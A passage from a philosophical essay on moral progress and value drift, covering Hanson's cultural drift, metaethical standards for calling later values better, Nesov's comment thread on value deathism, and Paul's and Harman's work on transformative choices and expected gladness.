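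The theory treats the arguments on each issue as fixed, which makes it hard to explain why the process began when it did, since a Roman could also have argued that slavery was cruel. The arguments may not be fixed, however. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes work by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues, who found that people debating women's control over their own bodies often use arguments about harm strategically rather than sincerely. If both sides can find a harm argument when they need one, neither has a lasting advantage.

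The theory predicts that opinion will keep moving towards whatever people can most easily defend by appeal to harm, fairness and liberty. Anyone who thinks these concerns cover most of morality can welcome that. But the equations don't account for whether an opinion is right, so they would give the same result for a harmful policy if its supporters had the more appealing case.

### Wealth and security

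Hanson thinks wealth explains past changes in values better than moral learning does. In *Testing Moral Progress*, his reply to Huemer, he cites research finding that national values vary mainly along two dimensions. One is closely related to wealth and includes many of the values Huemer wants to explain. Richer countries score higher on it, and a country's score rises as it grows richer, jumping when its wealth jumps. Within a country, however, people with these values are not richer on average, so the values seem to come from living in a rich society rather than from being rich.

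Huemer considered whether people have genes that make them liberal when they are safe and prosperous. He objected that evolution had no time to adapt people to rich societies, which hardly existed until recently, and that aristocrats, who were rich and secure, spent much of history oppressing everyone else. Hanson answers that human values could change with wealth even if the change brings no evolutionary advantage today. He adds that rich societies often behave differently from rich individuals. For example, rich people save more than their neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. Hanson thinks forager values are returning because wealth reduces the fear that first turned foragers into farmers.

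Hanson also argues that rational learning should not produce a steady trend. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure that slavery is wrong, and expects that after another year of reflection she will be 70 per cent sure. If she trusts that forecast, she should be 70 per cent sure now. She can consistently expect an equal chance of ending up at 70 or 50 per cent, but she can't consistently expect to move in a particular direction. Moral opinion has moved in a predictable direction for a long time, and Hanson takes this as evidence that something other than learning is moving it. This is a good objection to a theory about ideally rational people, but Huemer's theory is about biased people who give up their errors slowly, and they could produce a steady trend.

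According to Cofnas's summary, Buchanan and Powell think people evolved to let fear affect how much they care about outsiders. For early humans, strangers might carry disease, compete for food, attack, or weaken the beliefs that held the group together, but they might also be partners for trade and marriage. On this account, people who see signs of danger develop a morality that gives outsiders little weight, while people in safe and prosperous conditions extend their concern more widely.

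On this account, moral gains can be lost quickly. A pandemic or a long war could narrow people's concern within a generation, without giving them any new reason to think foreigners matter less. A convincing false alarm might have the same effect. The values someone approves in advance would therefore depend on how safe the future turns out to be.

Cofnas agrees that people who regard one another as dangerous won't become liberal, but he points out that this doesn't account for the treatment of women. Men oppressed women and ignored their wishes because women had less power, not because men thought women carried disease or were about to attack. Women's treatment improved partly because they demanded it, but protest can't be the whole explanation either, since people have also become more concerned about animals, which can't protest.

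Differences of power also affect how well people judge. Buchanan and Powell retell Alexis de Tocqueville's story of a letter that a French aristocrat wrote to her daughter before the Revolution. She is an affectionate grandmother, but she also mentions with approval that the authorities have broken the leader of a local tax protest on the wheel and hanged many of his followers, who were her neighbours. Tocqueville doubted that such callousness could survive without the extreme inequality that produced it. Inequality can also create misleading evidence. In a society that keeps women out of schools, people meet few learned women and conclude that women can't learn. Buchanan and Powell therefore put more trust in moral judgements made among people who can answer one another as equals.

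### Ideas that sound good

In his comment on Karnofsky's essay, Kokotajlo sketched a toy model of how several causes might work together, which he said he had made up on the spot. In this model, ideas spread more easily if they sound good and feel good to believe, if they help people solve practical problems such as growing crops, if they make the people they affect happier, or if they lead believers to have more children. He supposed that the last three mattered much more in small farming villages than they do in rich societies, where people can gain status by saying things that sound good.

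His example was the acceptance of homosexuality. Condemning gay people sounds cruel, but in a village it might have pushed relatives into having more children. As births came to matter less and sounding good came to matter more, the condemnation became less common. Most readers will consider that an improvement, but in the model, the reasons it happened have little to do with whether it was one.

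An example with invented numbers shows how the same trend could later do harm. Each idea gets a score for its advantage over its rival on each of the four counts, and each score is multiplied by how much that count matters in the society. An idea spreads if the results add up to a positive total. In this example, tolerance of gay people scores +2 for sounding good, 0 for practical use, +2 for happiness and −3 for births. The idea that teachers should never tell pupils an answer is wrong scores +2 for sounding good, −3 for practical use, −2 for happiness and 0 for births.

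| Society | Weights (sounding good, practical use, happiness, births) | Tolerance | Never correcting pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming village | 1, 3, 3, 3 | −1 | −13 |
| Rich society | 4, 2, 2, 2 | +6 | −2 |
| Still richer society | 7, 1, 1, 1 | +13 | +9 |

Only a good idea starts to spread between the village and the rich society, but a harmful one spreads too when the weights move further in the same direction. Someone who had lived through only the first period might reasonably conclude that society adopts better ideas as it grows richer. Kokotajlo compared this pattern to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure of something good becomes less reliable when people push hard to raise it.

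He had no real example of a bad change of this sort, and nobody has measured the weights, so the model shows only how such a reversal could happen.

### Hanson's theory of cultural drift

Hanson has since become much more worried about how values are changing. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, where he discusses his essay *Beware Cultural Drift*, he distinguishes three ways a culture can change. People may follow an evolved programme, such as one that makes them behave differently when they are crowded or rich. Selection may replace failing cultures with successful ones. He calls all other change drift, so his term excludes changes caused by selection, even if nobody steers them.

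Hanson thinks the world had hundreds of thousands of cultures a few centuries ago, when each peasant community could develop separately. Now it has a few very large ones, and their elites have much in common. He also thinks that people who celebrate cultural diversity mostly mean food, clothes and holidays, and would not welcome really different values about gender, family or religion.

Selection among cultures has also become weaker. Peasant communities lived near starvation and often faced epidemics and invasions, so those with harmful customs tended to lose out to others. Large modern cultures are rich and seldom fight wars, so they can keep harmful customs for a long time.

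The surroundings of cultures also change faster. New technology and new kinds of work can make a custom useless or harmful within decades, so a culture has to keep adjusting just to stay as well adapted as it was.

Finally, cultures now change faster from within. People revise their values about work, family and death within a lifetime, usually after factions fight over them, and the winners then explain why everyone should welcome the change. Hanson is not confident that any particular change is bad, but he expects a thousand of them together to do harm, because a random change to a working system is more likely to damage it than to improve it.

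A rough calculation shows why the strength of selection matters. Suppose every culture has a score for how well adapted it is, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and random changes lower the average by 0.2 in each generation. If the worst 20 per cent of cultures then die out and copies of the rest replace them, the average rises by 0.35, which more than makes up for the loss. If only the worst 1 per cent die out, it rises by less than 0.03, and cultures get steadily worse. Even with the worst 20 per cent dying out, cultures would get worse if changes in their surroundings and faster internal change together raised the loss to 0.4. These numbers are invented, and Hanson's argument depends on the real ones.

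Hanson's evidence comes largely from companies, which are easier to study than civilisations. He says that most innovation in an industry comes from good companies replacing bad ones, and that a successful company's culture usually decays, even though its managers can dismiss almost anyone and stand to make a great deal of money by preventing the decay. His host, Jim Rutt, had twice rescued a company whose culture had decayed, and guessed that about a third of such attempts succeed. Hanson suspected that even some of the apparent successes were failures. He expects the leaders of a civilisation to do worse than a company's managers because they have less power and weaker incentives. He admits that not all lessons from companies may apply to civilisations.

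In recent blog posts, Hanson has asked how a rational person should respond. He accepts standard decision theory, in which ultimate ends stay fixed, so he has to treat the values that a culture can change as means to deeper ends, which he finds hard to identify. He also argues that people are distinct from their values because they existed before acquiring them. They can ask whether the process that gave them those values has broken down.

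His tone was different in 2010, when he accepted that competition would give descendants different values. The two positions may be consistent, because he now worries that cultures compete too little to correct their mistakes. In both cases, he does not object to later values simply for being different.

Hanson's test is whether a culture is adaptive, which roughly means that it helps its members survive and spread. A cruel culture can pass this test. If Cofnas's history is right, the farming societies that exterminated egalitarian foragers were better adapted than their victims. Readers of Hanson's blog often think low birth rates are his main concern. Later marriage, longer education and careers for women tend to lower birth rates, but many people who value these things would not give them up to make their culture more likely to last. They still have some reason to care about their culture's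 survival, because their values may disappear along with the people who hold them.

Hanson's critics dispute several of the steps. Rutt suggested that the United States seems to contain two evenly matched cultures rather than one. Hanson replied that they are evenly matched in elections but not in universities, the media or the law. The surveys in which national values moved apart are also a difficulty for his argument, though elites could still be becoming more alike. One reader of his blog argued that elites gain prestige by expressing values that already appeal to people, so the direction of change depends on what people care about rather than being random. Even if that is true, it doesn't make the changes adaptive or good. Another reader pointed out that calling a culture broken already applies a value, in this case survival, which others may rank below justice or freedom.

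Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, argues almost the opposite: as generations pass on their norms and institutions, the process favours morally better ones, although he doesn't think objective moral facts guide it. In his account, growing societies extend the benefits of cooperation to more people, on fairer terms. People who try new ways of living show their neighbours that an oppressive norm was unnecessary, and scientific research discredits prejudices about group differences. Institutions then preserve these gains. Sauer expects some periods of decline and doesn't claim that progress is guaranteed. He and Hanson are partly measuring different things, so both could be right if, for example, a society became steadily fairer but had too few children to last.

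### What competition removes

Stronger selection among cultures would limit the drift that worries Hanson, but it could also remove values that nobody wanted to lose. For example, two communities might start with equal wealth. One rests every seventh day because its members love to, and its wealth grows by 4 per cent a year. The other works every day, and its wealth grows by 5 per cent. After 200 years, the community that rests has about 13 per cent of the combined wealth, and after 500 years it has less than 1 per cent. This can happen even if its members love rest as much as ever.

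People who value rest could work as hard as their rivals for now and rest later, when they are rich. That works only if their great-grandchildren still want to rest, after several generations in which the people who cared least about it did best. They could watch each new generation closely to make sure, but a group that sends out colonists without minding what they come to believe can expand faster than one that keeps its children close to home. So competition can also work against people who care about preserving their values, whatever those values are.

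Competition doesn't always have this result. Some values help people succeed, as Hanson said of love and friendship among ems. People can also agree to compete less. A law that closes every shop on Sunday lets shopkeepers rest without losing customers to one another, although customers can still buy from a country without such a law.

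## By whose standard a change counts as an improvement

Huemer and Cofnas could agree on every cause of the abolition of slavery and still disagree about what makes abolition an improvement. Anyone who calls a change an improvement is applying a standard. The standard might be a moral truth that holds whatever anyone thinks, the speaker's own values, the values of people who live after the change, or the values people would hold if they knew more. Philosophers compare these standards in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

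People can call a change progress without approving of it. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2016), in *On Locating Value in Making Moral Progress*, describes walking past a building site and noticing that the workers have finished the first floor. He can say that they have made progress even if he sees nothing valuable in the building, because he only means that they are nearer to their own goal. A historian can say in the same sense that Soviet planners made progress in abolishing private farming. But people who approve future values in advance expect those values to be better, so they need to explain what "better" means.

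### Four possible standards

A moral realist has a simple explanation, which is that better values are closer to the moral truth. But values don't get closer to the truth just because time passes. Something has to make them track it, so that people are more likely to adopt a value if it is correct than if it isn't. Suppose someone thinks that a proposed new value is as likely to be worse than the old one as to be better. Let *a* be the chance that society would adopt it if it were better, and *b* the chance that society would adopt it if it were worse. Once society has adopted it, the probability that it is better is

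*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose a proposed change in values is as likely to be for the better as for the worse. If society is equally likely to adopt better and worse values, adoption is no evidence that the new values are better, and the probability that they are stays at one half. If society is three times as likely to adopt better values as worse ones, the probability rises to 75 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, society would have to be nineteen times as likely to adopt the better ones.

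Huemer offers his account of less biased reformers to explain why *a* is larger than *b*. Realists who accept it have some reason to trust later values while such reformers remain influential. Realists who reject it need another way for moral truths to influence people's beliefs, because truths that nobody can detect have no such influence. Under realism, everyone alive in 2300 could also be wrong about morality, and further from the truth than people are today.

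Subjectivists think that what is good depends on what someone values. In one version, "future values will be better" means better by the values the speaker holds now. Most large departures from those values would then be worse. A liberal who prizes free speech for its own sake will count it as a loss if her descendants care nothing for it. She can't dismiss the year 2500 because she won't be there, since people's present values already cover events they will never see. One commenter on Nesov's post *Value deathism* pointed out that nobody would accept $1,000 during their lifetime on condition that someone tortured their family a minute after their death.

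But people can also want their present values to change. Another commenter wrote that his values would predictably change in response to future events, and that he currently wants them to. He values decisions made by people who have seen what the future is like and reflected on it. He treats learning and reflection as a trusted process, meaning one whose results he has reason to accept in advance. A subjectivist like him can approve some values before knowing what they are. His approval would not apply if a long war frightened his descendants into restoring slavery, because fear is not the process he trusts.

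Relativists think moral claims are true only relative to a standard, such as a society's or an era's. On this view, slavery was permissible by Roman standards but is impermissible by modern ones. Rønnow-Rasmussen quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who concluded in 1998 that relativism leaves "moral progress" without useful meaning. A year later, Posner said more cautiously that moral progress is "in the eye of the beholder". Emrys Westacott describes an opposing argument that abolition was plainly progress, so any theory that implies otherwise must be false. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks both arguments oversimplify, since realists and relativists can each make sense of progress in their own terms.

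A relativist can call abolition progress by modern standards. But to approve future values in advance, she also needs a reason to prefer the later standard to her own, and she can't say that it is closer to the truth. The values of 2300 will probably look better than ours by the standards of 2300, but that doesn't give her a reason, since National Socialist values also looked better than liberal ones by National Socialist standards.

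In *Morality* (1972), the British philosopher Bernard Williams criticised the idea that relativism obliges people to accept the values of others. Its supporters claim that "right" can only mean right for a given society, and conclude that it is wrong for one society to condemn another. But they mean this "wrong" to hold for every society, which their own premise rules out. A relativist makes the same mistake if she concludes that everyone ought to accept their descendants' values. If her own era's standard condemns slavery, she can condemn a future that restores it, and she will be right in the only sense of "right" that she recognises.

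Ideal-observer views take as their standard the judgement of someone better placed to judge than any actual person. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth described an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine everyone's experiences, has no personal stake or strong emotions, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal human. Other philosophers ask what we ourselves would value if we were better informed and thought more clearly. These views suit humility about present values because they allow that nearly everyone alive today could be mistaken. They also give some reason for hope about later generations, who will probably know more.

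But descendants can know more and still be poor judges if, for example, they are frightened or their rulers mislead them. Hanson's ems would know a great deal that people today don't, but that knowledge would have little to do with why they loved their jobs. They would love them because employers had copied people who love working. Someone who accepts an ideal-observer view should therefore ask how closely a future society resembles the ideal observer before trusting its values.

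Well-informed people might also fail to agree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the idea that humans would reliably converge on reflection a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Some of his friends would be happy with a future in which minds had the same perfect experience over and over, or lived blissfully in a simulation with no contact with reality. Yudkowsky thinks such a future would have lost nearly everything of value. Reflection might not resolve this disagreement. Carlsmith compares human minds to messy software with conflicting parts, so that small details determine how a person resolves the conflicts. If he is right, the question of what we would value if we knew more may have a different answer for each of us, and someone has to decide whose answer to use.

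| View | What would make later values better | When a person could approve them in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | They are closer to the moral truth | If people are more likely to adopt correct values than mistaken ones |
| Subjectivism tied to present values | Present values favour them | If they come from a kind of change that present values endorse |
| Relativism | They fit a chosen era's standard better | If the approver's own standard recommends it |
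| Ideal-observer views | Better-informed judges would share them | If descendants are likely to resemble such judges |

Each entry in the last column is a condition that future values could fail to meet, so none of these views supports approving whatever values come.

A single standard may also fail to rank two outlooks. Rønnow-Rasmussen imagines that in recent years Eve has lost her prejudices and Charlie has become very compassionate, and that neither seems to have made more moral progress than the other. If their progress were exactly equal, an Eve who was slightly less prejudiced still would be ahead of Charlie, but it can be reasonable to deny that she is. So Eve and Charlie were not exactly equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang concludes that some things are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

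The subjectivist need not count every departure from present values as a loss if those values can rank a future society neither above nor below our own. A society in 2200 that is kinder than ours but less honest might be one example. Some of Armstrong's examples of values without a direction, such as the balance between honesty and tact, could also be like this. People today would have no reason to approve of such a future as an improvement and little reason to fight it.

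### The exchange in the comments on Nesov's post

When a commenter told Nesov that some people are comfortable with value drift, Nesov answered that such people were wrong almost by definition, because a future that nobody optimises for our values is worse than it could have been. The commenter objected that nothing in the real world can be bad by definition. Nesov replied that buckets of apples are real too, but if a bucket holds twenty apples of at least 100 grams each, it follows that the apples weigh at least 2 kilograms.

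His reasoning is valid if "worse" means worse, by our present values, than the best future we could have had. But that future is rarely the alternative to drift. People who prevent drift might preserve a mistaken idea of what they value, or do great harm in the attempt. No one can settle by definition whether a drifting future would be worse than those outcomes.

The commenter then tried to allow for drift by suggesting that he values a future that the people living in it like, as long as their likes and dislikes came from ours by "honest value drift". Nesov replied that if the commenter values whatever future people value, he shares their values by definition and no drift has occurred. But if their values really do drift, he will eventually dislike situations that they like. If the commenter insists that he cares only whether they like their situation, Nesov thought, he is adopting a "fake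 simplified preference", like people who claim to value nothing but happiness.

The first interpretation doesn't distinguish between wanting people to get what they value and sharing their values. A father can want his daughter to have the career she likes without sharing her wish to be a dentist. Similarly, a person can want descendants to live as they choose without sharing their tastes, so it is coherent to value their satisfaction and recognise that their values have drifted.

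Nesov's charge of simplification is stronger, although it needs evidence because it is a claim about what people value. One test is to imagine descendants who came honestly, over many generations, to enjoy watching executions in stadiums. If the commenter objects to that future, he cares about something besides whether its inhabitants like it. Likewise, the father would not be content with some careers, however much his daughter enjoyed them.

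Someone in the thread also noticed that an empty world would satisfy the proposal, because nobody would be there to dislike it. In *Book Review*, Alexander imagines an economy with no humans left, where algorithms run banks that lend to companies run by other algorithms. The companies make batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to factories, and the factories build robots for other companies. This economy might keep growing and eventually reach other planets, but Alexander considers it pointless. The commenter could exclude it by requiring that the future contain people, but he would then be adding one of his own present values, and he might want to add more after considering other examples.

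Another participant asked what made drift "honest" and why that was good. "Value drift" made him think of values losing information at random. He could welcome descendants with different instrumental values if they served his terminal values better, because they had worked out more clearly what they wanted and learned to negotiate their remaining disagreements. Most subjectivists could approve this kind of future in advance, but that assumes terminal values stay much the same once people understand them.

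Other readers objected to the word "optimised". A future can be worse by the old values and better by the new ones, so nobody can call it unoptimised without saying which values they mean. One added that each generation's values will seem superior to those of its ancestors and descendants simply because they are its own. He saw no paradox in this, and thought it would be a mistake to conclude that people should never change their values.

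Nesov at least specified that he meant *our* values, but it isn't obvious who "we" are. A commenter distinguished the values of educated people in the modern West from those common to every civilisation so far, such as the view that you shouldn't stab someone who has just saved your life. He suspected that Goertzel and Hanson were thinking of the first kind when they accepted change, while Yudkowsky was mostly thinking of the second. If he was right, some of the disagreement would disappear, because a person could be relaxed about losing recent Western attitudes to work or privacy and still be alarmed by a future without gratitude.

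### Current values and the standard for revising them

A more useful proposal from the same thread was to distinguish a person's current values from the standard by which she revises them. One participant called that standard a "moral frame of reference" and pictured it as a branching bush of all the value systems she could reach from her present morality by hearing moral arguments. She doesn't know which argument will change her mind, because if she did, her mind would already have changed. But she can still say that some changes count as learning and that others, such as having someone rearrange the atoms in her brain, do not.

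Another participant compared the standard to a complicated program and current values to what a person knows so far about its output. Suppose a student runs a program that prints the digits of π and has read only 3.14. When she reads more digits, she learns something, though the program hasn't changed. Then someone secretly replaces it with a program that divides 22 by 7. Her notes still look right because that result also begins with 3.14. But the next digit is 2 instead of 1, and the more she reads, the more she is misled about π.

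On this account, harmful drift is a change in the standard, even if current values stay the same for a while. One participant found this slightly frightening. If aliens changed the direction of humans' future moral learning, nobody could detect it, because everyone would still be reasoning from the same current values. He asked on what basis people could refuse such a change if someone offered it. One possible answer is that people who want to correct their moral mistakes want to do so by the standard they already have, just as the student wants the digits of π and not just any digits.

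The distinction between changing values by one's own standard and changing the standard itself explains how a person can welcome moral arguments and still fear value drift. It is harder to apply to history. If children come to despise their parents' religion at school, they may have learned that its claims are false, or the school may have taught them to judge claims differently. The same standard can also lead to different values, so two generations could both follow it honestly and still find each other's values repugnant. And people who have already changed their standard will judge the change by the new one, so they are poorly placed to tell whether anything went wrong.

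### Values that are provincial and arbitrary

Alexander's defence of present values doesn't depend on their being true. In *Book Review* he concedes that a utilitarian, who judges a society by how happy its members are, would find it hard to object to ems who work eighteen hours a day and enjoy it. He compares their world to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where everyone is comfortable and content but few readers would want to live, because people care about other things besides comfort. Alexander calls his defence of admittedly "provincial and arbitrary" values a Lovecraftian argument, after H. P. Lovecraft, whose horror stories are set in a universe indifferent to humans.

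A person can consistently call a value arbitrary and still fight for it. They may call it arbitrary because they would have held a different value if they had grown up elsewhere, or because they see no reason to care about its object. Alexander's defender only has to admit the first reason. A mother knows that she would have loved a different child if she had married someone else, but this doesn't make her willing to exchange the one she has.

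Yudkowsky defends a similar position in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a critic who thinks it would be bigoted to impose human prejudices on the future and is happy to let it go its own way. Yudkowsky replies that the critic is probably picturing strange beings with rich and interesting lives, and so is still relying on human ideas of what makes a life interesting. He gives the example of a mind that has almost every human value except a dislike of repetition, and so might replay the single best experience it can find until the end of time.

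He agrees that people sometimes have to abandon old moral rules, but argues that they do so because of some higher rule. He also argues that changing human morals for the better "requires a criterion of improvement", which exists only in human brains. He felt less ashamed of the values that seem merely human once he understood that those which seem universal have the same evolutionary history.

Yudkowsky's argument works against people who think any change is as good as any other, but it is less clear how much change it rules out. Carlsmith asks what would follow if value were so fragile that even a small difference in a powerful agent's goals would ruin the future. The argument would then seem to apply to other humans as well as alien minds, since other humans' values also differ slightly from one's own. It would even apply to oneself after reading a book or falling in love. A person who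 applied it consistently would trust nobody with the future except, in Carlsmith's phrase, "the Self-Right-Now".

Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky doesn't hold this view, and that several assumptions could be changed to avoid it, including the assumption that some agent will pursue its goals to an extreme. Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, has compared moral systems to train lines that share a route across San Francisco and separate further out. A religious believer and a utilitarian agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but they would want very different things if either could rearrange the universe. In a society where nobody has that power, small differences in values usually have small effects, so a defender of provincial values can tolerate descendants who differ somewhat from her and still resist those who would keep slaves.

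### Whether the origin of a value matters

Present values owe a lot to accidents of birth and upbringing. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen illustrated this in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000) with one of his own philosophical beliefs. As a graduate student at Oxford, he had learned to accept a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and he noticed that people who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. He thought he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone there. This bothered him because where he studied had no bearing on whether the distinction was sound.

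*A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) makes a broader argument of this kind. Natural selection has greatly influenced what humans value. People who cared about their children, for instance, tended to leave more descendants than people who did not. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the moral truths they think exist independently.

If realists answer that natural selection has no relation to moral truth, then it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had given humans correct values. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. If realists answer that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths, they are offering a scientific explanation, which Street thinks is a poor one. Parents care for their children because the children of such parents survived. Saying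 that the parents also noticed a moral truth adds nothing to this explanation.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, disputes the second part of the dilemma. He argues that the three main objections to the idea that moral attitudes track moral facts are flawed, so realists can resist Street's conclusion. Even if he is right, that isn't enough to defend pre-approval, because the ability to recognise some moral facts might have evolved long ago without making cultural changes over the next few centuries reliable.

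Street is arguing against realism, not urging people to give up their values. She thinks anti-realists can accept that non-rational causes shaped human values without regarding those values as mistaken. If what is valuable depends on what people value, there is no independent truth about value for them to have missed. Accidental origins are therefore most troubling for someone who claims to have discovered a truth, as Cohen did about his distinction, and much less troubling for someone who never claimed that, like Alexander's defender.

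But even an anti-realist can have reason to reconsider a value after learning where it came from. A woman might discover that her contempt for a neighbouring people began with a government's wartime lies. She values honesty, and she may have believed the lies herself, so her other values give her a reason to doubt this one. An accidental origin alone doesn't give her such a reason. If it did, it would count equally against the values of future generations, whose upbringing will be just as accidental, and so would be no argument for preferring theirs.

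In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), Cohen also argued that existing valuable things deserve some protection even when people could replace them with something better. A person who would demolish a fine old building to put up a slightly finer one cares only about how much value the building has, whereas people who love it want to keep that particular building. Cohen thought it was also reasonable to value things for their place in one's own life. He had used the same pencil eraser for decades and would not have wanted to exchange it for a new one.

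A preference for keeping what already exists can be strong without being absolute. Suppose someone scores a local festival at 100 and adds 10 because it already exists. She will refuse to replace it with a new event that scores 105 but accept one that scores 150. A person with no such preference would replace the festival in both cases.

Cohen wrote mainly about valuable things, not the values people hold, but many valuable things last only as long as people care about them. A language dies when parents no longer want their children to speak it. So his argument gives people a reason to want some of their values to survive even if the replacements would be slightly better. Cohen, a socialist, denied that this kind of conservatism gives anyone a reason to preserve injustice. He could therefore tell a slaveholder that slavery is unjust and that its long history gives it no claim to survive.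 Alexander's defender would also fight the slaveholder, but he has called his own values arbitrary, so he may find it harder to explain what the slaveholder has got wrong.

### Whether anti-realists can doubt their deepest values

The best case for pre-approval began from humility about present values, which might be badly mistaken. Moral realists can easily make sense of this, because they think moral facts are independent of people, who can therefore be wrong about them. Expressivists have a harder time, because they think moral judgements express attitudes such as approval instead of describing facts. Some expressivists, called quasi-realists, try to show that people can still speak sensibly about moral truth and error.

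Suppose a quasi-realist says that eating meat is acceptable but adds that she might be wrong. She can mean that she might change her mind if she learned more, imagined other lives more vividly or became more consistent, and that she would regard the change as an improvement in her outlook. On this account a moral belief is mistaken if it would not survive such improvements, rather than if it fails to match an independent moral fact.

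Andy Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), grants that this explains many ordinary doubts, but he sees a difficulty with stable beliefs, which are those that would survive every change their holder would regard as an improvement. The quasi-realist can still say that another person's stable belief is wrong. A racist may be so committed that nothing he would count as an improvement could change his mind, but she judges him by her idea of improvement, not his. If one of her own beliefs is stable, however, no change she would regard as an improvement could show that it is mistaken. She therefore has to think that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that she can't.

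*Gibbardian Humility* (2014) treats Egan's objection as a charge of smugness, and argues that the charge is less worrying once we consider what is wrong with being smug. Another reply is that Egan confuses what would happen with what could happen. Perhaps no improvement *would* lead the quasi-realist to give up a fundamental belief, but she can still think that one *could*. His objection also has a practical limit, because nobody knows which of their beliefs are stable. She can doubt any particular value, even one she considers fundamental, by doubting that it would survive further learning.

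That gives her a reason to listen to descendants who have changed their values by learning things she doesn't know, but not to defer to descendants who have a different idea of what counts as an improvement. If people in 2300 keep slaves and no argument or experience they would recognise as an improvement could change their minds, she can still call them fundamentally mistaken. They can say the same about her, even if neither side has made an error of reasoning or is missing any facts.

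## Whether later approval justifies a change

The people of 2300 will probably be glad of their values, whatever those turn out to be. Hanson appealed to this kind of approval when he asked readers to see the em era as its residents would, and a defender of pre-approval can do the same. If everyone who lives through a change ends up pleased with it, someone who objects beforehand may just not know what is good about it. Philosophers have studied this reasoning most closely in individual lives, where the same person makes the choice and later judges it.

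### Vampires and teenage mothers

The philosopher L. A. Paul imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. In OUPblog's *Vampires and life decisions*, the offer is one painless bite that would permanently give you immortal strength and speed, intense new senses and very good looks. You would also have to avoid sunlight, sleep in a coffin and drink the blood of humanely farmed animals. Paul adds in *The Transformative Experience* that all your friends and relatives have already accepted and tell you it is the best thing ever.

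Vampires' testimony is worth something, because it shows that they are not miserable. But the bite changed what they value as well as what they know. A vampire's love of the night is evidence that the bite makes people love the night, but it doesn't show whether you should want to become a vampire if you love the morning.

Paul calls such experiences transformative. Ammann lists becoming a parent, living in an entirely new culture and nearly dying as real examples, and notes that people can hardly foresee how these will change them. In her book *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul suggests choosing based on whether you want to discover what the new life and its new preferences would be like. This gives a curious person a reason to accept the bite, but someone can want to find out what vampires value without judging that those values are better.

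Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, asks when expected gladness is a reason to act. One evening she couldn't decide whether to work on her paper or see a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day if she had, which seems sound. A fourteen-year-old could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby, since she knows that she would love the child and never wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl should wait. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad of that too, so the same reasoning supports both choices.

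We can't solve the puzzle by calling the young mother's gladness a mistake. She can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer a world with her child in it. Harman argues that what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and the fourteen-year-old doesn't love this child yet. (Harman also discusses parents who decide against a cochlear implant for a deaf baby. She thinks they should prefer the implant and acknowledges that this is controversial, but her objection to relying on later gladness needs only the weaker claim that they don't have to prefer going without it.) Appealing to the strength of the gladness doesn't solve the puzzle either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and can only just support them. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but once that child was born, Mary would find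 the thought of the child not existing unbearable. If she prudently stopped at four, she would feel much less strongly about that choice.

Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence that it is the better one. For example, she would be glad she spent an evening working because working was the better choice. The expectation stops being good evidence when she knows that her gladness would come from something else, such as misleading information, love for a particular person, or an inability to identify with the person she would otherwise have become.

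People in almost any future generation will love others in the society they grew up in and will hardly be able to imagine themselves as products of a different one. They would therefore probably be glad of their society's values whether or not those values were an improvement. In a similar case from Harman, someone who likes her habit of challenging authority knows that joining the army reserves would make her respect authority, and that she would then be pleased with the change. Harman does not think this shows that she should enlist.

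Future attitudes sometimes matter. A man of twenty who cares nothing for walking but knows he will love it at seventy seems to have a reason to look after his knees. Derek Parfit, the British moral philosopher, thought subjectivists could not explain why future reasons have authority now. In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer agrees that future reasons sometimes have this authority but thinks Parfit was only partly right about it. The walker's case is easier than the vampire's because he will come to love walking whatever he does, while the vampire loves the night only because he was bitten.

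### Binding a future self or consulting one

Some people foresee a change in their values and try to stop it from having any effect. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should regard the man asking for her consent as someone else.

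If her middle-aged husband asks for the land back, she may reasonably feel that only the young man could release her from her promise, and that he no longer exists. The young man foresaw that his older self would be delighted to keep the estates, and gave this no weight.

But the young man could have been wrong about something. Suppose the older man has learned that the peasants would lose the land to creditors within a year, and he wants to revoke the document so that he can give them the land in a safer way. His younger self would have wanted his wife to listen. The young man should have asked her to refuse if comfort had changed his mind, and to consent if he had learned something that mattered by his original ideals.

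Families of people with dementia face a similar choice, often without a promise to guide them. Franklin-Hall (2024) points out in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that people acting in someone's best interests don't ordinarily consider what that person used to care about. But people in the later stages of dementia may lose values that were once important to them, and their families then have to decide whether those earlier values still count. It would be odd to ignore them just because the present ones are more recent, since the person didn't lose the earlier values by learning that they were mistaken.

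In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes a person as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. He proposes that, because the present self decides for the whole collective, it should consider the future selves who will live with the results, and perhaps also past selves who made sacrifices for it. It may still give its own values a bit more weight.

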